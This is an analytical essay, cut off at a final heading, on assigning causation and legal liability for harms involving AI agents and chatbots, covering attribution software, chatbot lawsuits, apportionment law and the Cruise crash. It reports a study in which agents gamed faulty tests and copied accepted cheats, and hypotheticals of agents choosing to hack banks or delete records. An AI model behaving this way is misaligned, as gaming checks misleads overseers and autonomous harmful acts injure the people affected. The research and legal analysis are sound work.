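Du and Chen designed the Audita software for harms that have several causes, or none that anyone should be held responsible for. Before anything goes wrong, each agent signs every message it sends, lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and states the message's intended effect, such as opening a valve. At regular intervals, the software publishes a short code computed from the messages, so that an investigator can later check who wrote what, in what order, and whether anything is missing.

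After an incident, the investigator defines the bad outcome as a condition that became true at some moment, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. The software follows the chain of citations to collect every message that leads to the outcome. It then checks whether each message's effect occurred and reached the outcome. If the agent's plant in Case C opened its valve an hour after the fish died, this check excludes the order to open it. Audita therefore rules out preempted causes before it considers what might have happened instead.

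The software searches the remaining messages for causes using Halpern's 2015 definition, under which a cause can be a set of events, such as the discharges of two plants in Case C. It calculates each agent's degree of responsibility with the same formula as Alechina and colleagues, so each plant again gets 1/2. A cause can also include a failure to act, such as a stop order that a supervisor should have sent but didn't.

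Finally, for each set of messages it finds, the software replays the events without them. It reports the set as a cause only if the probability of the bad outcome falls by at least a preset amount. For Case C, it would rerun the day with two valves closed instead of one.

Du and Chen prove that this procedure agrees with the NESS test if the situation is monotone, meaning that an additional action or omission never prevents the harm. In Case C, both methods count all three plants as causes. The proof doesn't cover a river where a farmer's clean water dilutes the waste, or an agent that undoes its own earlier steps. The proof also concerns only who counts as a cause, and the NESS test gives no basis for the figure of 1/2.

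### Breaking a rule and causing a harm

Audita reports four findings about each agent: what duties it had, which of them it broke, its degree of responsibility for the outcome, and how bad the outcome was. Separating breach from causation allows for combinations that can't be shown by naming a single culprit. For example, a plant that opened its valve without permission an hour after the fish died broke a rule but didn't cause the deaths. An agent that faithfully passed on a faulty instruction may be a cause without having broken any rule.

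Someone has to write down the duties first, and the finding of culpability depends heavily on how they do it. When Du and Chen varied the duties but kept the causal facts the same, the finding changed in 69.8% of cases. They also prove that no check based on the record alone can clear every agent that followed its duties and still catch every wrong answer that caused harm, because an agent can follow all its duties and be wrong. In Case B, the triage agent may have followed every rule it had. The hospital's failure to test the agent would appear in the findings only if someone had listed testing as a duty.

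Their first experiment used a team of AI agents solving school mathematics problems. One agent planned, three solved, one combined the answers and one checked the result. Du and Chen inserted faults and compared each method's degrees of responsibility with the correct ones, adding up the differences:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 |
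| Remove one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without its list of duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, told the right answer to each problem | 0.170 |
| Audita, not told the right answer | 0.159 |

Without the duties, Audita did no better than removing one step at a time, so its advantage here came from the duties, not its graded account of causation. The correct degrees of responsibility also depended on duties, which favours a method that uses them. In 138 of the 145 failures, the correct attribution included both a solver and the agent that combined the answers, so a method that identifies only one culprit could rarely match it. With a smaller language model, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111).

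A second experiment simulated robot accidents, with patterns drawn from 42 public accident records. Audita made no errors on five patterns, including two commands that were each enough to cause the accident, and a stop order that nobody sent. In 300 further accidents that were nobody's fault, it blamed no one. Language models that read the logs blamed someone every time, although their instructions allowed them to answer "none". Audita's perfect score shows only that the software applies its own definition correctly when a simulator supplies all the facts. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 40.8% of the time, slightly less often than the same language model did by just reading the log.

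### When removing any one agent changes nothing

*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture, not yet built, for investigating such incidents. Recorders outside the agents' control would log every model call, tool use, message, memory change and delegated task. The proposal pays particular attention to redundancy. If someone replays Case C with one plant removed at a time, the fish in the river still die each time, so each plant appears to have had no effect.

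Their remedy is to compare those single removals with the removal of everyone at once. The effect of a removal is how far it lowers the probability of the harm, and the comparison gives a number they call the synergy residual:

residual = (effect of removing all − sum of the effects of removing each alone) / effect of removing all

If each plant in Case C counts as an agent, removing all three lowers the probability of the fish dying from 1 to 0, and removing any one has no effect. The residual is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. Other rivers give other values:

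| Situation | Effect of removing all | Sum of single effects | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 300 plants, two units needed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two plants, both needed | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| One plant discharges two units, the agent's plant one | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A value near 1 shows that the group produced the harm although hardly any member could have prevented it alone, so the three operators can't all excuse themselves by pointing to replays in which the fish still died. It doesn't show that any particular member contributed, since adding a fourth plant that discharged nothing would leave the residual at 1. It also doesn't show that anyone was careless or planned the harm, because engineers often build in redundancy so that one failure won't stop a system, and such a system can score just as high. The residual can't be used to divide the damages either. Sardianos and colleagues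 warn against reading 1 minus the residual as the individuals' share, which would be 200% for two plants that were both needed.

The value also depends on who is counted in the group. In Case C as first described, an AI agent runs only one of the plants. An investigator who counted only AI agents would find that removing the whole group had no effect, and the formula would then divide by zero.

### An example that other agents follow

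An agent can also contribute to a harm by showing others how to cause it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited tricks to get past the test, and only 7% of agents working alone cheated. Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

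One way to measure the example's effect is the attributable fraction, the share of the followers' cheating that would not have happened without the example. Here it is (94 − 4) / 94, or about 96%, assuming that the example put nobody off cheating. If ten agents saw the example, the agent that set it would be responsible for about nine extra cheats. That shouldn't reduce the followers' own responsibility, since each could have refused. One of the models Vaid tested, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Because both the follower and the agent that set the example can be responsible for the same cheat, the totals can exceed the number of cheats, as with degrees of responsibility.

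Several examples together raise the same problem as Case C. In another experiment, the share of agents that cheated rose from 44% when they could see no accepted cheat to 96% when they could see one and 100% when they could see three. Removing all three examples would lower the rate by 56 points. If the rate with two examples is between 96% and 100%, removing any one of the three would lower it by at most 4 points, so each of the three agents could say, almost correctly, that its own example made no difference. The three single removals then account for at most 12 of the 56 points, and the residual is at least (56 − 12) / 56, or 0.79.

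The check that accepted the cheat contributed as well. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so whoever set up a check that rewards cheating may share the responsibility. But even after an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

Even honest agents had some influence on whether others cheated. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. A score based only on causal influence would hold those teammates partly responsible for the cheating, although they did as they were told. This is a strong reason to assess breach separately from influence, as Du and Chen do.

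An investigator couldn't apply these percentages directly to a real incident, because the agents' behaviour varied between tasks. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on one programming problem, but on another all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

### What a replay can miss

A replay is useful only if it reproduces the original events when nothing has been changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this by saving a simulated task at 24 points and restarting it from each. The restarted copies always agreed with each other, so an investigator who compared only the copies would have found nothing wrong. But the copies differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. Once they saved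 that too, every copy matched the original.

Du and Chen obtain exact replays by using models they can run themselves and processing one replay at a time, because processing several together changes how the computer rounds its calculations. An outside investigator can't do this with a closed model that its developer may update or withdraw. The alternative is to run each version many times and compare how often the harm occurs. With a 5% chance of error, Du and Chen's formula requires the observed fall in probability to exceed

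2 × √(ln 80 / 2n)

where n is the number of replays of each version. With 100 replays, that is about 30 percentage points. Confirming a 15-point difference, as in Case B, would take about 390 replays of each version, and a one-point difference about 88,000. The formula is cautious, and a sharper test would need fewer. Still, the smaller an agent's contribution, the more expensive it is to prove. Sardianos and colleagues would make no causal claim at all if the model had changed too much for a meaningful estimate.

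Searching for combinations of causes also takes a lot of computing time. Audita took about one second with eight candidate actions and 62 seconds with 14, so the time roughly doubled with each added action. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about 47 days.

Some influence is never recorded. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the recorded channel, part of the responsibility could no longer be seen, though Audita didn't shift it onto anyone else. An agent might also copy a teammate's trick but cite only the planner's instruction. Audita treats a citation as the agent's own statement of why it acted. Sardianos and colleagues would not accept an agent's account of its reasoning as evidence of a cause, which seems wiser, since such accounts can leave out what influenced the agent.

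The investigator also has to decide what "removed" means. Suppose a second repair agent stands by in Case A and would have run the same destructive command if the first had not. If the investigator removes the first agent and lets the second respond, the 50 records are still lost, but if the second stays inactive, as it actually did, the records survive. Sardianos and colleagues would calculate both results and report how many other agents the investigator had to hold to their actual behavior. The first result is useful to an engineer who wants to prevent a repeat, and the second to a court that wants to know which agent deleted the records.

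Removing an action can mean deleting it from the agent's memory or undoing it in the world. If the investigator deletes the employee's mistake from the repair agent's history but leaves the 900 records missing, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. To find the full effect of the mistake, the investigator has to start the replay before the mistake happened.

Even a perfect replay covers only the software. An investigator can rerun Case A on a copy of the database. In Case C, a replay can show that the valve stays closed, but a biologist has to say whether the fish would live. In Case B, it can show where a better triage agent would have placed the patient, but the chance that the delay caused the death is still one in three. Similarly, deleting a supervisor's approval from the record doesn't show what the supervisor would have decided if the agent had given them different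 advice.

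## When a human choice stands between the AI's output and the harm

The agent in Case A deletes the records itself, but a chatbot mostly produces text, so any harm depends on what somebody does after reading it. The company that runs the chatbot can argue that the harm came from this person's choice and not from the text.

Lawyers call such a choice an intervening act. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says that in English law, meeting the but-for test is usually not enough for liability if an intervening act "breaks the chain of causation". A developer can therefore avoid liability for a death that would not have happened but for its chatbot's answer.

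Whether a human choice breaks the chain of causation depends largely on how free and how foreseeable it was. Suppose that in Case B a nurse has to approve the triage agent's ranking, and approves it without looking. A developer that sells the agent as a way to save nurses' time should expect this, so the approval probably wouldn't protect the developer. If the nurse noticed the mistake and left it there out of spite, that choice probably would protect the developer. The developer needs to have foreseen only the kind of thing that happened, not the particular nurse or occasion.

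Even a deliberate act doesn't break the chain of causation if the defendant had a duty to guard against it. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in his cell. The police argued that he had made a free choice, but the House of Lords held them liable because a duty to prevent a choice would be worthless if the choice ended the liability. A claimant also has to prove factual causation, which the family of John Jones failed to do in their claim against his psychiatrist.

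### Taking the victim as found

If a chatbot harms a user who was already ill, the company usually cannot excuse itself by saying that a healthy person would have come to no harm. A wrongdoer must take the victim as found, which means paying for the whole injury even if an unusual weakness made it much worse. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal burned a worker's lip. The tissue was already precancerous, the burn set off a cancer, and he died. His employer was liable for the death, although most people would have had only a burn.

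Mental illness can also make a person's choice less free. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a man became severely depressed after a factory accident and killed himself nearly six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death because the depression had impaired his capacity to choose freely. American courts have traditionally held that suicide breaks the chain of causation, but many make exceptions where the defendant's wrongful act caused the mental illness or the defendant had custody of the person.

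The rule has a limit that matters a great deal for chatbots. It covers harm that a victim's weakness made worse, but not harm that the weakness would have caused anyway. Suppose a chatbot has a fault that raises the number of deaths among its users, with these invented figures:

| Per 100,000 users | Serious prior illness | No such history |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths without the fault | 200 | 1 |
| Deaths with the fault | 300 | 5 |
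| Extra deaths | 100 | 4 |
| Attributable fraction | 33% | 80% |

If courts had only these statistics, the families of users with no history would win and the families of users with a serious illness would lose, though the fault killed 25 times as many people in the second group. The rule that a defendant takes the victim as found wouldn't help the losing families, because they would not have shown that the fault caused the death. They would need evidence about the particular person, such as the conversations.

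### The arguments in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Their seven claims, listed in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), include defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life. According to Daily Journal, they say he went from using it for homework to discussing suicidal thoughts with it over his last seven months. Their lawyers call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". On this account, the designers should have expected a teenager to rely increasingly on the chatbot, so his choices don't break the chain of causation.

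The family's complaint also alleges that OpenAI could block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer of November 2025, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. The company also attributed any harm at least partly to his misuse of the product.

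Raine's prior illness doesn't excuse OpenAI if the conversations made it worse. The illness matters to the but-for question because it makes it more plausible that he would have died anyway. The misuse argument is about intervening acts, and it is weaker if OpenAI could foresee the misuse. A company that trains its chatbot to respond to suicidal users must expect some of its users to be suicidal.

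The 100 referrals could help either side. OpenAI can argue that it acted responsibly, and that if so many referrals changed nothing, one more safeguard would have changed nothing either. The parents can reply that the system detected the danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation. Ending the conversation or alerting a parent is a different kind of step from making another referral, and nobody knows whether it would have helped.

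His parents don't have to show that ChatGPT was the only influence on him, because California judges tell juries that harm can have more than one cause. The defendant's conduct must have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial one. But conduct is normally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so the family would normally still have to show that the harm wouldn't have happened without ChatGPT.

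### Similar suits with different facts

Other plaintiffs avoid some of these difficulties. Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, had no history of mental health problems, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents his family. The group says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, and alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If that is right, the absence of any earlier illness will make it harder for OpenAI to argue that he would have died anyway, but easier to argue that nobody could have foreseen his death.

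The reverse is true of a Californian with bipolar disorder who sued in July 2026. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports his allegations that he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT, and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His illness was apparent from what he wrote, which helps him show that the harm was foreseeable, but he has to separate the chatbot's effect from that of the illness.

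In some suits the user didn't intend any harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. If she followed the schedule, that was her choice, but she didn't intend to harm herself. The same applies to the former Florida pastor who says the chatbot discouraged him from seeking care. People ask for medical advice in order to act on it, so their reliance on it is a weak reason to consider the causal chain broken.

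Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and both deaths have led to lawsuits over his conversations with ChatGPT. The executor of Adams's estate alleges in a California state court that ChatGPT accepted "every seed" of his delusions and built on them, according to Courthouse News. Soelberg's own estate has sued in federal court over his suicide. Both deaths followed from the same delusions, but the courts could decide the two cases differently because Adams never used the chatbot and was killed by someone else.

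As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot caused a death or injury in any of these cases. The rulings so far have mostly been procedural. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge joined 13 suits, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In April a federal judge refused to pause the suit by Soelberg's estate while the state case went ahead (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

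The best-known earlier decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which concerned the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had used a different company's chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let part of the case proceed and then refused to allow an early appeal, as George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) records. A judge deciding whether a case can proceed at that early stage assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the decision didn't establish that the chatbot caused the suicide. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026.

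*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly accusing it of making unfounded claims about safety. A state that proves a company misled consumers may not have to prove that the product caused any particular death.

### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Prosecutors charged a student, Phoenix Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty. In May 2026, Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of the victims, sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. A survivor filed a separate suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

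Joshi's lawyers say that Ikner had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT and that the system could recall earlier ones. According to CyberScoop, they argue that his questions, taken together, gave reason to worry that he planned to cause harm, possibly at his own university. In the complaint, quoted by News From The States, they call the chatbot's responses the "foreseeable result" of a system built to keep users engaged. They also say that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

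IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told the FSU Shooter Targeting Children Would Draw More Attention* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said ChatGPT gave factual answers widely available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) similarly argues that the chatbot seems to have given neutral information in response to questions that were "not obviously asked with murderous intent".

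In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises two of the company's arguments, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Joshi answered in October that the First Amendment's protection of free speech doesn't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

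The reply about public sources compares the AI with a search engine. That comparison matters much less if OpenAI's alleged wrong was failing to connect hundreds of conversations and alert somebody than if it was answering the questions. The public availability of each answer doesn't show whether a warning would have worked. Reason's defence has the same limitation, since it considers the questions one at a time, while Joshi's case depends on considering them together.

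The gunman's deliberate choice is also a weaker defence to a claim that OpenAI failed to warn of the attack. A duty to warn would exist only because someone might choose to attack, as with the duty to the prisoner in *Reeves*. OpenAI's argument that it had no such duty is therefore very important. If the court rejects it, Joshi must still show that a warning would probably have reached the police in time and led them to stop the attack.

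### A knife-maker who can see the knife

English courts are likely to start from a general presumption against liability for other people's crimes. According to Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce compares AI developers to a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer presumably knows that some customers will misuse its knives, but it isn't generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation.

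The taskforce concludes that a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI system was obviously dangerous, or the company had the power to prevent the misuse and failed to use it when it should have. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, liability would require more extreme circumstances the more general-purpose the system is. A&O Shearman mentions a related basis for liability, creating the "source of danger" that allowed the misuse.

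The analogy fits some AI systems much better than others. A knife-maker can't see what happens to a knife after selling it, and the developer of a model that anyone can download is in a similar position. But a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers processes every message and can suspend an account. The exception for preventable misuse could therefore matter more for chatbots than for knives.

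For example, a woman suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. She says he could not otherwise have produced them at such "volume and speed", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). This is like Case A, since he might have harassed her anyway and she claims the chatbot added to it. In April 2026 a California judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order shows that the company could cut off his access, but it doesn't show that OpenAI caused the harassment.

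The taskforce's rule about misuse doesn't fit *Raine* well, because a suicidal teenager isn't a bad actor in the ordinary sense. English cases such as *Corr* and *Reeves* would be a better guide.

The taskforce takes almost the opposite view of harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously. It thinks a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Mandagere explains that the taskforce compares such a system to a child. Courts usually don't treat a child's act, even a deliberate one, as breaking the chain of causation. An adult who gives a small child matches can't avoid liability by pointing out that the child chose to light one.

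Responsibility therefore depends largely on who chose the harmful step. A user who tells an agent to hack a bank is misusing it, but if the user only asks for money and the agent decides to hack a bank, the agent has acted autonomously.

### How people judge a user and an AI system

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado tested how ordinary people react to this difference. In five experiments, British and American participants read about a theft from hacked bank accounts. They then rated the human and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, for causality, blame and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the outcome would have been without each one's contribution.

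In Study 1, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decided by itself to hack accounts. Participants rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80.4 against 42.2) and as more blameworthy (78.4 against 45).

Study 2 varied how much the human had decided. Study 3 swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Each used about 160 people. The average ratings for causality were:

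| Study | What happened | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 42.2 | 80.4 |
| 2 | Human tells AI to hack, AI does it | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| 2 | Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| 2 | AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 |
| 3 | AI tells human to hack, human does it | 84.4 | 56.3 |
| 3 | AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 |

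In the first four rows the AI always does the hacking, so its closeness to the theft can't explain why the order reverses when the human chooses the means. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people look for whoever acted knowingly and without outside constraint. People also seem to see an AI that follows instructions as less free than a human who does the same, since a human could have refused.

Participants weren't simply applying the but-for test. When the user ordered the hacking, they rated the user about 20 points higher than the AI as a cause, even though they thought the theft was about as unlikely without the user's contribution as without the AI's.

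Study 4 added the developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors, and the user ordered the hacking. Participants rated the user and the developer about equally as causes. They thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm, but blamed the user more. In the other version, the developer skipped the tests, the user asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack. Participants rated the developer about as high as the AI. They judged the developer similarly whether it had ignored the test results or skipped the tests.

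Adding the developer hardly changed the AI's ratings but lowered the user's, especially when the user had only asked for money. The user's ratings fell even though this version also said that the user had left the system unsupervised. Some philosophers worry that autonomous AI will create a "responsibility gap" in which no human answers for the harm. These participants readily held a human responsible, though often the developer instead of the user.

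Study 5 divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the human had ordered the hacking, the human scored 88.7 as a cause, the tool 56.7 and the model 51.8. When the human had only asked for money, the tool scored 78.4, the model 68.7 and the human 25. The human had scored 50.9 for the same request in Study 2, where the story treated the AI as one system, so describing the AI in more detail roughly halved the human's rating.

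### From a rating to a verdict

These results are some evidence about juries, because courts often rely on common sense to decide legal causation, and in American civil trials that is usually left to jurors. They suggest that a user who asked for something innocent would benefit from emphasising the agent's freedom and the developer's failure to test it, and that a lawyer could shift responsibility away from a user just by describing the software as several components. English civil trials rarely have juries, though judges may share these intuitions.

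The participants read short stories in which the facts were certain and answered alone, whereas a real jury would hear disputed evidence, receive instructions from a judge, and discuss the case before deciding. All the stories concerned a bank theft, so we can learn little from them about *Raine*, where the person who made the last choice was also the victim. They don't test redundancy either, since no story included another hacker who would have emptied the same accounts.

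The ratings are even less informative about who ought to pay. They can't be read as percentage shares, since the two causality ratings in Study 1 add up to more than 120. Nobody can collect damages from the AI, and its rating of 80.4 doesn't determine whether the developer, the deployer or the user should pay instead. That depends on what each of them had a duty to do and could have prevented. Carro and Lagnado describe their work as explanatory, not normative. Explaining that an agent has two parts doesn't halve the user's duty to supervise it, so if jurors would react as if it did, judges have a reason to warn them against doing so.

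## Dividing liability among developer, deployer, user and victim

Once a court has found several parties liable, it has to decide how much each pays. Aryan and colleagues describe the usual procedure as two steps. The court first splits the damage, as far as it can, into parts with separate causes. It then apportions each part among the parties who caused it, often according to their fault.

In Case A, the first step is nearly enough to divide liability, because the agent's 50 deletions are a separate loss from the employee's 900. But if those 50 deletions pushed the company into bankruptcy, the bankruptcy is a single loss that can't be divided, and the agent's developer could be liable for all of it.

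### How a 10% share can cost the full amount

Suppose an AI agent runs a crane on a building site. The developer left a fault in the software, the site's owner (the deployer) switched off an alarm, and a contractor (the user) gave the agent a careless instruction. The crane injures a passer-by, whose damages are $1 million. All three mistakes were necessary for the accident. A court assigns 10% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the contractor and 60% to the site owner, who is insolvent.

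Under joint and several liability, each party owes the passer-by the full $1 million, but the passer-by can't collect more than that in total. Under several liability, each party owes only its own share.

Without the fault in the software there would have been no injury, so the developer caused the whole of it, and so did each of the other parties. The percentages only compare the parties with one another. If a 10% share meant that the developer had caused a tenth of the injury, joint and several liability would be hard to defend.

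The passer-by can therefore collect $1 million from the developer. The developer can then bring a contribution claim, asking the other liable parties to cover their shares. Because the site owner has no money, a court would normally divide its 60% between the developer and the contractor in proportion to their own shares of 10% and 30%. The developer would end up with 25% of the bill and the contractor with 75%.

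| Rule | Developer pays | Contractor pays | Passer-by goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | $250,000 | $750,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, contractor also insolvent | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Several | $100,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Several, contractor also insolvent | $100,000 | $0 | $900,000 |

English courts apply joint and several liability to indivisible injuries, and set contributions under a 1978 statute. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) points out that a contract can change the outcome. For example, a hospital that has agreed to cap its developer's liability at one year's licence fee might pay a patient in full and recover very little from the developer.

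Many American states mix the two rules. Some apply joint and several liability only to defendants whose share passes a threshold, such as 50%. In the crane example, only the insolvent site owner passes it, so the passer-by gets no more than under several liability. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If $400,000 of the passer-by's damages were for economic losses, the developer could owe that amount plus 10% of the other $600,000, for a total of $460,000.

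### When the victim was careless too

An English court can reduce damages, but not to zero, if the victim's own fault contributed to the harm (contributory negligence). According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, quoted by Pinsent Masons, the reduction depends on how much the victim was at fault and how far that fault contributed to the harm. The taskforce's examples are a user who ignores an AI system's warnings and one who fails to step in when errors first appear. It thinks the defence is best suited to cases involving commercial users. In the bankruptcy version of Case A, a court could make a large reduction because the company's own employee deleted the first 900 records.

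When there are several defendants, the order of the calculation matters. In *Fitzgerald v Lane* (1988), a pedestrian walked onto a crossing when the lights were against him. One car hit him and threw him into the path of another, which also hit him. The trial judge thought that the pedestrian and the two drivers were equally to blame, and awarded him two thirds of his damages. The House of Lords held that the judge had treated two separate questions as one. A court should first compare the victim's conduct with that of the defendants as a group, and then divide the defendants' share between them. The pedestrian received half. On this approach, an injured user's share of the blame shouldn't shrink just because the AI system came from four companies instead of one.

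In most American states, a victim who bears more than about half of the fault recovers nothing. A user who was 60% at fault for their own $1 million injury would receive $400,000 in England and nothing in those states.

The victim's fault also weakens the case for making the other parties cover an insolvent defendant's share. Suppose the 30% in the crane example belonged to the passer-by, who had ignored a barrier. The developer would owe $700,000 under joint and several liability and $100,000 under several liability. Some American states instead spread the insolvent party's 60% over everyone else at fault, including the victim, so the developer would pay $250,000.

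### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed a road against a "Do Not Walk" signal and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of a driverless taxi, which hit her again and then dragged her along the road. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors that was both its developer and its deployer. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed the sequence in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission:

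| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane; braking now would just avoid her |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at about 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second |
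| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, and drags her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The taxi moved off again because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to pull over. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but because of a map error, the software didn't treat that lane as an acceptable place to stop.

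This is Case A with a person instead of a database. The Nissan driver is a but-for cause of all the injuries, since the taxi would otherwise have passed the pedestrian without touching her. Cruise is a but-for cause only of whatever its taxi added. In principle, a doctor could attribute scraped skin and any crushing of the leg that ended up under a rear wheel to the dragging. A broken bone might have come from either car, and if nobody could tell which, a court might have to treat it as an indivisible injury.

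How much harm the taxi added also depends on what it is compared with. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. Compared with that driver, the taxi added the dragging. Compared with a car that braked the instant she landed in its lane, it also added the impact and the wheel running over her. Braking slightly later might still have made the impact less severe, but Exponent did not calculate by how much.

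Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, favours a more demanding comparison. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators, wrote that the accident would not have occurred but for the Nissan. Koopman calls this "narrowly true". The taxi had been tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and its predictions were consistent with a collision between them almost two seconds before it happened, but the software did not account for that possibility. Koopman also points out that the dragging could have continued for up to 100 feet if the car had not detected a problem with its motion.

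Exponent and Quinn Emanuel both worked for Cruise. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel also represented General Motors (GM), and that the firm's report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Exponent's view that a human driver would have hit the pedestrian deserves more scrutiny than its finding that no attentive driver would have driven on, because the first helped its client.

The police judged the Nissan driver "most at fault" and cited the pedestrian as well. Cruise later settled with the pedestrian, so no court divided the liability.

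Regulators acted against Cruise partly over what it had told them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose a manoeuvre that "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". The department could make that accusation without establishing which injuries the dragging caused. The utilities commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face a penalty for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments.

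Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to deceive anyone. Cruise's managers had concentrated on correcting news reports that blamed the taxi for the original collision. The Nissan had indeed hit the pedestrian first, but the managers left out what their own car had done afterwards.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

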